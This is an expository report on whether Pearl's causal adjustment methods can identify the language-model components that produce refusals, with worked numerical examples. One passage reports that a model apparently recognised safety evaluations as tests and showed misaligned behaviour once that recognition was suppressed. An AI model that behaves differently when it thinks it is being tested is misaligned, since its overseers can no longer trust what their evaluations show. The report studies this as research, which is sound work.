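# Can Pearl's back-door and front-door adjustments identify which components make a language model refuse?

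## Background on refusals, activations and causal graphs

Large language models that serve as assistants may refuse to write a threatening letter, and may also refuse a harmless question that contains a violent word. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, try to find the parts of a network that produce these refusals. They can record every number a model computes while it answers, and they easily find parts whose numbers are high when the model refuses and low when it complies.

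Such a pattern does not establish a cause, because the prompt affects both the model's internal numbers and its answer. A part of the network that responds to violent words will be active on most requests for help with violence, and the model will refuse most of those requests, even if another part of the network causes the refusal. Statisticians call this confounding, and they face it whenever they have observational data but no experiment. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed two well-known methods for dealing with it, the back-door and front-door adjustments. Both calculate the effect of a cause from observational data alone, given certain assumptions. Whether those assumptions suit a language model depends first on how the model computes its answer.

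### From prompt to answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream. At each token's position, the stream starts as that token's embedding. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes the stream only by adding to it.

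Attention heads move information between positions. For the token at position i, a head calculates a weight for every position up to and including i, takes the weighted sum of the streams at those positions, multiplies it by learned matrices and adds the result to the stream at i. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feedforward network) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, puts each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product back. A layer therefore does two additions:

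x_mid = x_old + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one. Only this choice involves chance, so the same prompt gives the same internal numbers every time.

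In this report, a *component* is a part of the network whose output a researcher can record and replace: an attention head, an MLP layer, or a direction in the residual stream. A direction is a unit vector r with as many entries as the residual stream vector x, and its output is the dot product x·r, which measures how far x points along r. The *activation* of a component is its output on a given prompt. Refusal studies often record activations at the end of the prompt, because the model computes the logits for the first token of the answer there. Foo and Lee (2026) do this in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) treat that position as the model's "decision state" in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

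Because components only ever add to the stream, its final value is a sum of the embedding and every component's output. The logits are a sum too, if one treats as constant the rescaling that models apply to the stream along the way. It is tempting to read a head's importance for the word "Sorry" straight off its term in that sum. But later components take the stream as their input, so a change in an early head also changes what the later ones add. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a stripped-down transformer of two layers, each with one head that merely multiplies the stream by a matrix, W1 or W2. Its final stream is

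x + xW1 + xW2 + xW1W2.

Each term is a route through the network, and xW1 and xW1W2 carry the first head's effect. A component's *bypass* is all the routes from prompt to answer that do not pass through it, so the first head's bypass consists of x and xW2. In a full-sized model with dozens of layers and many heads in each, the bypass of a single head is nearly the whole network.

### What counts as a refusal

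Models decline requests for different reasons. Joad and colleagues distinguish requests that break a safety or content policy, requests the model cannot fulfil, such as transcribing audio, and requests that leave out something the model needs. They treat over-refusal, in which the model mistakenly declines a harmless request, as a separate category.

The harder disagreements concern mixed replies, such as one that opens with "I can't help with that" and then helps. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts this as a refusal, since its label depends only on whether the assistant says anywhere in the reply that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, because the model produced the harmful material, and the same reasoning would make the first reply compliance too. If a reply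 steers the user towards something safer without saying so, *Which Words a Model Fears* does not count it as a refusal, but *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of models in Indic languages, counts any offer of a safe alternative as one. A component that made a model redirect people in this way more often would therefore affect refusal under the Indic-language study's definition but not under that of *Which Words a Model Fears*.

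Refusing is also different from avoiding harm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a judge model, instructed to ignore whether the answer is harmful, to rate from 0 to 100 how far a reply answers the question. The distinction matters most for small models, which often accept a request and then supply useless information. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) describes such replies as nearly impossible to judge, even for human labellers.

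### Scoring refusals by phrases, judges and logits

The easiest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". According to *CompOrca* (2026), most work uses a list of thirteen phrases that Zou and colleagues compiled in 2023 to score jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into not refusing. It adds that later studies found the list unreliable even for that purpose. How many refusals such a list misses depends on how they are worded. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a longer list of 31 phrases on 200 replies from 32 models, against the consensus of two human annotators. Of the replies that the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals, but it flagged only 53 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the others were worded indirectly. Phrase matching did better on XSTest, a test set built around harmless questions that sound dangerous,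 where Joad and colleagues found that it agreed with people on 90.0% of replies.

Phrase lists are also less reliable for comparing models at different stages of training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), phrase matching usually found more over-refusal in fine-tuned models than the classifier LlamaGuard-3 did, but it found less in a base model (0.4% against 3.2%). A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so it has no standard way of declining. In a causal study, a phrase score would make a component that controlled only apologetic wording look like a cause of refusal.

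A judge model, which reads the prompt and the reply and returns a label, classifies indirectly worded replies more accurately. On the same 200 replies in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, GPT-4o matched the human consensus 94.0% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 90.5% of the time. Joad and colleagues report 96.3% for the classifier WildGuard on XSTest. That figure covers only the 401 of 450 replies on which their annotators agreed, so it leaves out the hardest tenth.

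Labels disagree most on responses that fall between full compliance and outright refusal. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), agreement was 97% for outright refusals and 49% for partial ones. *CompOrca* labelled about 4.2 million training examples using five votes each, and contested examples (3.97%) were about three times as common as unanimous cases of non-compliance (1.28%).

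Raw agreement can also make a judge look more reliable than it is when one label is rare, because two raters who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring perfect agreement as 1 and the agreement expected by chance as 0. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which sorts refusals by their wording, the judge matched human labels 96.1% of the time on whether a refusal began with an explanation, yet kappa was only 0.552. Errors may also cluster on a few prompts. When native speakers checked the judge in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, kappa was 0.85 or higher in every Indic language except Telugu, where it was 0.56. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements. A study of a component may use only a few dozen prompts, so misjudging four of them could determine its result.

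Surface wording also affects judges' decisions. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested eleven models on choosing the safer of two replies. Starting a reply with an apology shifted the results by more than 2% for nine of the models, and by more than 10% for some. This evidence is indirect because the models were comparing safety, not labelling refusals, but a refusal-related component might add just such an apology.

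The last common score needs no written reply at all. Foo and Lee take the logits z for the first token of the answer, a list R of tokens that open refusals ("I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and others) and a list C of tokens that open compliant answers ("Sure", "Here", "Certainly" and others), and compute

G = log Σ_R exp(z) − log Σ_C exp(z).

G is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the refusing tokens' total probability to the complying tokens' total probability. At G = 0 the two totals are equal, and at G = 3 the refusing tokens are about twenty times as probable. One run of the model gives a graded number, which makes G convenient for measuring the effect of altering components one by one.

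However, the score depends on the token lists. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses the same kind of formula but includes "First", "Step" and "Let's" among the complying tokens and leaves out "Okay" and "Certainly", so its scores are not comparable in size with Foo and Lee's. "Okay" is a particular problem because Qwen 3, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, starts that reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it is about to refuse, as *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* points out. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) score refusal by the log-probability of the single opening "I can't", which they note is low even for prompts the model refuses. Such a score may rank prompts usefully, but it is not the probability of a refusal.

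Foo and Lee checked G against labels for 180 full replies from one model, Qwen2.5-Omni. The sign of G matched the label for 81% of the replies, and for 97% of those where G was above 3 or below −3. It matched for only 70% of the 60 replies written during interventions on the model, because the interventions had brought G close to zero. Causal studies rely on runs of this kind. A change in G may also leave the written answer unchanged. Interventions that moved G by similar amounts in four models changed the outcome for three quarters of the refusals in one model and for none in another. A study that reports only G has measured an effect on the first token, and it needs full replies to show any effect beyond that.

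### Causal graphs

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, an introductory textbook, describe a city where ice cream sales and violent crime rise and fall together. Neither causes the other; hot weather raises both. Write T for the day's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, S for sales and C for the number of crimes. The textbook's structural equations, one for each variable, are then

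T = U_T

S = 4T + U_S

C = T/10 + U_C

The U terms stand for everything else that affects each variable, such as a public holiday, and the textbook assumes that they are independent of one another. The equals sign here means "gets its value from". Algebra would let us rewrite the equation for S as T = (S − U_S)/4, but this would be wrong as a causal equation because ice cream sales do not affect the temperature. A causal graph shows the direction with an arrow into each variable from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation, which here gives S ← T → C. *Causal inference in statistics*, an earlier survey (Pearl, 2009), explains that an arrow means one variable may affect another, while a missing arrow means it does not. This graph therefore assumes, among other things, that sales have no effect on crime.

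Temperature is a *confounder* of ice cream sales and crime, a common cause that makes them vary together. Suppose heat raises crime only by bringing people outdoors. The number of people outdoors is then a *mediator*, a variable on the path from cause to effect. Suppose also that a police patrol comes to the square whenever the ice cream queue is long or a crime has taken place. The patrol is then a *collider*, a variable with arrows coming in from both sides.

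These roles determine what happens when an analyst compares only days that share the same value of a variable. Sales and crime are unrelated among days of the same temperature, and so are temperature and crime among days with the same number of people outdoors. Holding a collider fixed can instead make unrelated variables related. For example, among days of a single temperature, a long queue and a crime might each occur on half the days, independently, with a patrol sent whenever either occurs. The probability of a crime on patrol days is then 2/3. It falls to 1/2 if there was a long queue and rises to 1 if there was none, since a crime must then have brought the police. Pearl and colleagues do this arithmetic with two coins and a bell, and show that holding a consequence of the collider fixed has a weaker effect of the same kind. If a neighbour reports every real patrol and imagines one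 on half of the other days, the probability of a crime on reported days is 4/7, and it again falls to 1/2 if there was a long queue.

Refusal is a collider when several components contribute to it. If a researcher keeps only the prompts that a model refused, some components may therefore seem to trade off against each other even though they have no such connection in the network.

The general rule, called d-separation, concerns paths, which are unbroken runs of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent among cases that share the same values of Z. In the example, T blocks S ← T → C, and the path through the patrol is blocked as long as the analyst does not condition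 on the patrol.

Confounders and mediators can look the same in the data, because holding either one fixed may remove an association. Pearl concludes that no purely statistical definition of confounding can work. The analyst has to choose the direction of each arrow in the causal graph from knowledge of how the system works.

### Observing a value and setting it

If we leave out U_S and U_C, the city sees 320 sales and 8 crimes on an 80-degree day, and 200 sales and 5 crimes on a 50-degree day. Someone who sees only the sales figures can predict crime perfectly. Suppose the council then fixes sales at 200 every day. Pearl writes this as do(S = 200), which means replacing the equation for S with S = 200 and leaving the other equations unchanged. An 80-degree day still has 8 crimes. If the temperature averages 65 degrees, crimes average 6.5 a day whether the council fixes sales at 200 or 320.

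For a cause A and an outcome Y, P(y | a) is the probability of y among the cases in which A happened to have the value a. P(y | do(a)) is the probability of y if someone changes the system so that A has the value a in every case. On the graph, do(A = a) removes the arrows into A and keeps the arrows out of it. *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of the same textbook, adds the condition that the intervention must have no side effects. If the council enforced its limit by posting police outside every ice cream shop, crime might fall even if ice cream had no effect on it.

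A randomised experiment carries out do(a) physically. When a coin toss sets A, nothing else in the system influences A, so P(y | a) in the experiment equals P(y | do(a)).

### Identification

Without an experiment, an analyst must rely on recorded data and a causal graph. A causal quantity is *identified* if these determine its value uniquely. In Pearl's definition, any two causal models that satisfy the stated assumptions and produce the same distribution of observed data must also give the same value for the quantity. Finding two such models that give different values for an effect shows that the effect is not identified.

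Two models of the ice cream city form such a pair. In both, ice cream sales are S = 4T, where T is the temperature. Crime is C = T/10 in the first model and C = S/40 in the second, so ice cream causes crime only in the second. The models produce identical records, but under do(S = 200) an 80-degree day has 8 crimes in the first and 5 in the second. We could choose between them with an assumption that rules one out, but not with more records of the same kind, even if they included the temperature, because days with the same temperature always have the same sales. If holidays also affected sales, some days with the same temperature would have different sales, and comparing crime on those days would show which model is right. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, accordingly defines identifiability over positive distributions, in which every combination of values has some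 chance of occurring.

That paper presents the back-door and front-door criteria, which test whether a causal graph allows an effect to be calculated from observational data. It opens with an example in which a randomised trial cannot be run. A researcher wants to know how much soil fumigants raise oat yields by controlling eelworms, but the farmers insist on deciding which plots to fumigate. Their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which is unknown and closely related to this year's. The researcher must therefore work out which measurements and assumptions could replace the trial.

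Someone who has only a log of a language model's activations and answers is in much the same position. With access to the model itself, they could overwrite a component's output during a run and see how this affects the answer. This technique is called activation patching.

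## Stating the effect to be measured and drawing the graph

A researcher who reports that a component causes refusals could mean several things. The component's output may change how often the model refuses. It may account for the difference between the model's answers to two particular prompts. Or it may represent something, such as the harmfulness of the request, that leads the model to refuse. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of interpretability research, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) raise this last possibility when they ask whether a refusal came from a concept of toxicity or from something that merely accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. They expect a model that relied on the concept to behave more safely on unfamiliar prompts.

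An *estimand* is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. These findings have different estimands, and a component can score high on one and low on another.

### Three things to measure

Write X for the prompt, A for the component's activation and Y for the answer, with Y = 1 for a refusal and Y = 0 otherwise. For simplicity, let the component be either on (A = 1) or off (A = 0). The *effect of setting the activation* is

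E[Y | do(A = 1)] − E[Y | do(A = 0)],

where E is the average over a stated set of prompts. It compares the refusal rate when someone forces the component on for every prompt with the rate when someone forces it off. The set of prompts and the way of scoring refusals are both part of the estimand.

The *indirect effect* concerns a pair of prompts: x, which the model usually refuses, and x′, which it usually answers. If Y(x) is the average outcome on x, then changing the prompt from x′ to x has a total effect of Y(x) − Y(x′), and some of this may pass through the component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define that part as

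Y(x) − Y(x, A(x′)),

averaged over the pairs in the study. The last term is the outcome when the model reads x but the component outputs what it would have output on x′. If the component has the same output on both prompts, the indirect effect is zero, however strongly the model would react to some other value. Mueller and colleagues accordingly warn that the choice of replacement value affects which components look influential. Researchers may take it from another prompt, set it to zero or add random noise, and these operations pick out different components.

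Whether a component *carries a concept* depends largely on what changes its activation. If it carries harmfulness, making a request harmful should change its activation even when the wording stays much the same, and adding violent vocabulary to a harmless request should not. Testing this requires intervening on the prompt and, unlike the other two estimands, a definition of harmfulness. A component could pass this test and still have no effect on refusals, because later parts of the network might not use its output.

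### The graph for a single model

All three estimands refer to the same causal graph:

X → A → Y

X → B → Y

B is the bypass. Every component in a transformer has one because the residual stream carries information past it, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out. The arrows into Y include the later layers that combine A and B.

In the ice cream example, the analyst had to use background knowledge to decide which way the arrows pointed. In a language model, the architecture determines most of their directions. Mueller and colleagues treat the network's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output, with the prompt as an exogenous variable, meaning one whose causes lie outside the graph. An activation at the end of the prompt cannot affect the prompt, and the answer cannot affect that activation because the model has not yet written any of it. Activations from later in the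 reply would be more complicated, because by then the model's input includes part of its own reply.

The graph contains the path A ← X → B → Y, which confounds A and Y just as temperature confounds ice cream sales and crime. The simplest such confounder is a *shared input feature*, a property of the prompt that affects both the component and, by other routes, the answer. Alarming wording would be one if two components responded to it and both promoted refusal. Two different properties can also cause confounding if they tend to occur in the same prompts.

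A confounder produces an association by varying from case to case, but a study of one model uses the same weights for every prompt. Safety training therefore doesn't belong in the graph as another confounder, even though it shaped the component and is the reason the model refuses anything. The weights determine how strongly X affects A and A affects Y, but they cannot explain why the model refused one prompt and answered another.

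This changes if a study combines several models. Suppose a component is always off in a base model that refuses 5% of prompts, and always on in the safety-trained version, which refuses 50%. In the combined records the component predicts refusal well, even if overwriting it would change nothing in either model, because the weights now vary and confound the comparison. Changing the weights is also a different intervention from changing an activation. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers should state their claims in causal terms, and lists changing the weights as a separate kind of query.

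### A numerical example

Suppose that a researcher gives a model 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Most of the harmful prompts contain alarming words and most of the harmless ones do not. The component responds only to the wording, so A = 1 for every alarming prompt and A = 0 for every plain one. The probability of a refusal is

P(refuse) = 0.1 + 0.7 × harmful + 0.1 × A,

where "harmful" is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The bypass carries the harmfulness. The model's random choice of tokens is what makes this a probability.

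| Prompts | Number | A | P(refuse) | Expected refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | 400 | 1 | 0.9 | 360 |
| Harmful, plain | 100 | 0 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Harmless, alarming | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Harmless, plain | 400 | 0 | 0.1 | 40 |

In the researcher's records, the model refused 380 of the 500 prompts where the component was on (a rate of 0.76) and 120 of the 500 where it was off (0.24), a raw difference of 0.52.

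The effect of setting the activation is much smaller. Forcing the component on for all 1,000 prompts would give a refusal rate of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, since half of the prompts are harmful. Forcing it off would give 0.45. The true effect is therefore 0.10. The other 0.42 of the raw difference is confounding, because 80% of the prompts that turn the component on are harmful, compared with 20% of the others, and 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.42. Comparing only prompts of equal harmfulness would remove the confounding.

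The indirect effect depends on the pair of prompts. Replacing a harmless, plainly worded prompt with a harmful, alarmingly worded one raises the probability of refusal from 0.1 to 0.9, and one eighth of that increase (0.1) passes through the component. If both prompts are harmful and only the wording differs, the total effect is 0.1 and all of it passes through the component. If both are plainly worded and only the harmfulness differs, none of the effect does. A researcher could therefore correctly report that the component carries all, an eighth or none of the effect of changing the prompt, so a percentage means little without a description of the pairs.

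The component does not represent harmfulness, but its activation matches the prompt's harmfulness in 800 of the 1,000 cases. Someone who looked only at when it was active might well label it a harm detector.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate Pearl's distinction between three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactual. At the level of association, a researcher finds that activations in some layer predict whether the model refuses. This does not show that the layer computes refusal. The figures 0.76 and 0.24 are evidence of this kind. At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces the activations and the refusal rate changes. This establishes an effect under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks. The figures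 0.55 and 0.45 describe an effect of this kind.

A counterfactual question is about a single case. Joshi and colleagues take a prompt on which someone has already jailbroken the model, and ask what change in the activations would have made it refuse. Averages from an experiment are not enough to answer such questions. In the numerical example, turning the component off would reduce the expected refusals among the 400 harmful, alarming prompts from 360 to 320. This could happen because 40 refusals become answers, or because 80 refusals become answers while 40 answers become refusals. To find out which, the researcher must hold fixed everything else that produced the original reply.

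Most sciences can't test counterfactuals directly. A doctor, for example, can't restore a patient's exact circumstances and try another treatment. With a language model, a researcher who has saved the random draws used to sample each token can rerun the same prompt with those draws and one activation changed. This makes counterfactual questions about activations unusually tractable. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, and list when activation patching amounts to a true counterfactual as an open question.

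They also examined how often the wording of interpretability papers goes beyond what the methods support. They rated 186 claims from 50 papers on both the level of evidence the method could provide and the level the wording implied. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) used language above the level of their method. Typically, researchers had intervened on a component and then described it as encoding something.

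This figure depends heavily on the coding rules and on who applies them. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the initial coding under human oversight. When seven models repeated the classification from fixed instructions, their estimates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, with Opus 4.5 at 41.9%. Agreement on the level implied by the wording was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. They also rated hedged claims such as "may encode" as if they were unhedged. Their checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an associational claim, two levels below where the coding placed it. The survey is better evidence that researchers lack a common vocabulary than that half of their claims are exaggerated, and Joshi and colleagues say it does not show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

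In another position paper, *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked more specifically whether papers state the assumptions under which their evidence would support a causal conclusion. One of them coded ten papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Eight relied wholly or partly on what Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution. For example, these papers reported that changing a component changed the output, and treated this as support for a causal account without saying what else would have to be true.

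In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers. Again neither found a dedicated section on assumptions, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which would hardly ever show such a section. The result for the ten papers is therefore more informative, despite the smaller sample. The two coders also disagreed a good deal. Cohen's kappa was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, and the number of papers that substituted a metric for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to code. It could equally mean that the categories were vague, or that abstracts contain too little information to apply them.

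The disclosure norm they propose does not depend on these counts. Under this norm, a paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. The main text should number the assumptions and give reasons for believing them. For each core assumption, the paper should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a finding that would count against it. It should also discuss how its conclusions would change if the assumption were false. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the intervention does not work by activating a dormant pathway and that the output score measures the behaviour in question.

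Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for substance. Even a brief statement would help in the numerical example. To present 0.52 as the component's effect, the researcher would have to write that nothing about the prompts affects the component and also affects the answer by another route. Any reader who knew that most of the alarming prompts were harmful would see the problem with that claim.

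### Choosing the variables

A more basic objection is that someone has to choose the variables before drawing the graph, and no causal method makes that choice. "Harmful" might mean illegal, dangerous or against the developer's policy, and each definition would sort the prompts differently. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, notes that many methods of causal inference give different results for the same system depending on the variables used. If the choice is subjective, the precision of the resulting graph and estimates may be misleading.

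Woodward assumes that some choices of variables are better than others, and proposes criteria for making them. A poor choice can leave the intervention ambiguous. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (2022) discusses total cholesterol, which combines a type that raises the risk of heart disease with a type that lowers it. Raising the total by ten points could mean raising either type or both, so the total has no single effect on heart disease, even without confounding. The paper proposes that an intervention is well-defined only if the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it.

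The numerical example has an ambiguity of this kind. Real activations are rarely just on or off. If a researcher counts every activation above some threshold as "on", then do(A = 1) could mean setting the component slightly above the threshold or far above it, and the model might respond differently to each. The researcher can avoid this by stating the actual value or taking it from a named prompt.

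Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that causal claims depend on the chosen variables. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends this dependence on practical grounds, since on the interventionist view causal concepts exist to help people reason about how they could manipulate things. Joshi and colleagues take a similar view of concepts inside models. The concepts a researcher can find in a model depend on how they can probe it, just as telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one requires a magnet. If two concepts always vary together in the prompts, researchers cannot use the data to tell them apart. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say which explanations their experiments could not distinguish, without assuming a uniquely correct list of concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic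 Interpretability*, are more confident. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, so how well an explanation fits a model is well defined.

The objection is strongest against claims that a component carries a concept, because those claims depend directly on how someone defines and labels harmfulness. It is weaker against claims about the effect of setting an activation. Researchers still choose which component to study and how to score refusals, but once they specify the component, two values for its activation, a set of prompts and a score, another team can repeat the intervention exactly. The result may be uninteresting if they chose badly, but it does not depend on anyone's idea of harm unless the scoring does.

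### Whether usefulness is enough

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this much causal theory. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a more distant goal. The paper's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. They had derived the direction from a single pair of prompts and had only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals.

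Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that will still hold elsewhere. They cite probes based on sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features. Such probes have failed when the type of data changed. Google DeepMind's team reports much the same experience. It expected these probes to generalise better than others and found that by and large they did not. The team also warns that people who optimise for a proxy may exploit its quirks. One core difficulty it names is causal, because it involves checking that a change in behaviour reflects awareness of the test and is not a side effect of the intervention.

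In the numerical example, someone who predicted a refusal whenever the component was on would be right 76% of the time. A pragmatist might reasonably use the component as a low-compute warning signal. But if the users changed and sent only harmless prompts, half of them alarmingly worded, the accuracy would drop to 55%, while the effect of setting the activation would still be 0.10. A pragmatist who tested the signal on new prompts, as the team recommends, would discover the failure. The causal analysis adds a reason to expect the failure and shows which prompts to try. Prediction may be enough for a tool that will only ever see one kind of prompt, but it is not enough to support a claim about what causes refusals.

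### One effect, many explanations

Even a perfectly measured effect may be compatible with several accounts of how the model works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) demonstrates this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking for each input whether it is 1 while the other is 0.

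The researchers first looked for subnetworks that could compute XOR perfectly on their own. They found 85, each with an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose values matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. This search was stricter because it also required the output to change just as the algorithm predicted when the researchers swapped in values from other inputs. Both algorithms passed, with a combined total of 159 different placements in the network. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another, because they involved different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

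The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Choosing the simplest explanation did not leave only one either. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model. The largest test used a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and it enumerated subnetworks only in the last few layers, where it found 3,209. How common the problem is in large models remains unknown, but the paper argues that anyone who thinks it disappears with scale needs to show why.

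The effect of an intervention does not depend on which explanation is correct. Overwriting a given neuron in the XOR network with a given value has one result for each input. Likewise, a researcher can establish that a component changes the refusal rate by 0.10 without knowing what algorithm the model uses. Calling the component "the refusal mechanism" is a much stronger claim. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful intervention does not show that a component is necessary for a behaviour, or that it is the only one that could produce it. In the numerical example, the model would still refuse 80% of harmful prompts with the component switched off.

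## Adjusting recorded activations for the prompt

In the numerical example, comparing prompts of equal harmfulness would reduce the raw difference of 0.52 to the true effect of 0.10. The back-door adjustment generalizes this comparison. It can be computed from a log of prompts, activations and answers, without an experiment.

### The criterion and the formula

A back-door path from a cause A to an outcome Y is a path that starts with an arrow into A. Pearl says that a set of variables Z satisfies the *back-door criterion* if no variable in Z is a descendant of A and Z blocks every back-door path. The effect of A is then

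P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z).

To use the formula, an analyst sorts the cases into groups that share a value of Z, finds how often y occurs in each group when A = a, and averages these rates, weighting each group by its share of all cases. The raw probability P(y | a) averages the same rates but weights each group by P(z | a), its share of the cases where A = a.

*The Effects of Interventions* derives the formula for a single confounder Z by comparing the system as it normally runs with the system after someone has set A. Write P_m for probabilities in the altered system. The law of total probability gives

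P(y | do(a)) = P_m(y | a) = Σ_z P_m(y | a, z) P_m(z | a).

Setting A removes the arrows into it, so A and Z become independent and P_m(z | a) = P_m(z). The intervention does not affect Z, so P_m(z) = P(z). Y depends on A and Z in the same way whether A took its value naturally or was set by the intervention, so P_m(y | a, z) = P(y | a, z). Substituting these three equalities gives the formula. The third equality would fail if a back-door path were still open, because cases with the same z but different values of A would also differ in something else that affects Y.

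In the numerical example, let Z be the true harmfulness of the prompt. Half of the prompts are harmful, so

P(refuse | do(A = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55

P(refuse | do(A = 0)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45

and the difference is the true effect, 0.10. The raw rate of 0.76 comes from the same group rates, weighted by the make-up of the prompts that turn the component on (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

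The back-door criterion forbids adjusting for descendants of the component, meaning anything it affects. In a network, it is easy to record these activations and adjust for them by mistake. If a later layer passes on the component's output, grouping runs by that layer's activation hides part or all of the component's effect on refusal.

### Adjusting for the whole prompt

The back-door criterion doesn't require researchers to define or label harmfulness, which is hard to do. Within a single model, every back-door path from a component A runs through the prompt X, as in A ← X → B → Y. The prompt is not a descendant of the component, so X alone satisfies the criterion. *The Effects of Interventions* also gives a general rule that adjusting for a cause's parents is enough. A component's parents are the residual stream vectors it reads, and researchers can record all of them exactly, something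 they can rarely do for a cause in an observational study.

But the formula can't be computed, because it requires P(y | a, z) for both values of A in every group, and the component always outputs the same number on a given prompt. If it was on, there are no runs of that prompt with it off, and the refusal rate for such runs is zero divided by zero. Grouping by the residual stream fails for the same reason, since the component's output is a fixed function of the stream. In the numerical example, adjusting for the whole prompt creates 1,000 groups, 500 with the component always on and 500 with it always off. Running each prompt a hundred times would make the refusal rates more precise, but still no group would contain both values of A. Even grouping by harmfulness and wording together is too fine, since each of the four groups has only one value of A.

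The missing requirement is *positivity*: every value of the cause being compared must have some chance of occurring in every group. An equivalent version of the formula in the textbook chapter makes its role visible:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(a, y, z) / P(a | z).

The denominator, called the propensity score, is the probability that a case in group z has A = a. When A is a component's activation and z is a complete prompt, this probability is always 0 or 1. Pearl's theorem covers only positive distributions, so this does not contradict it.

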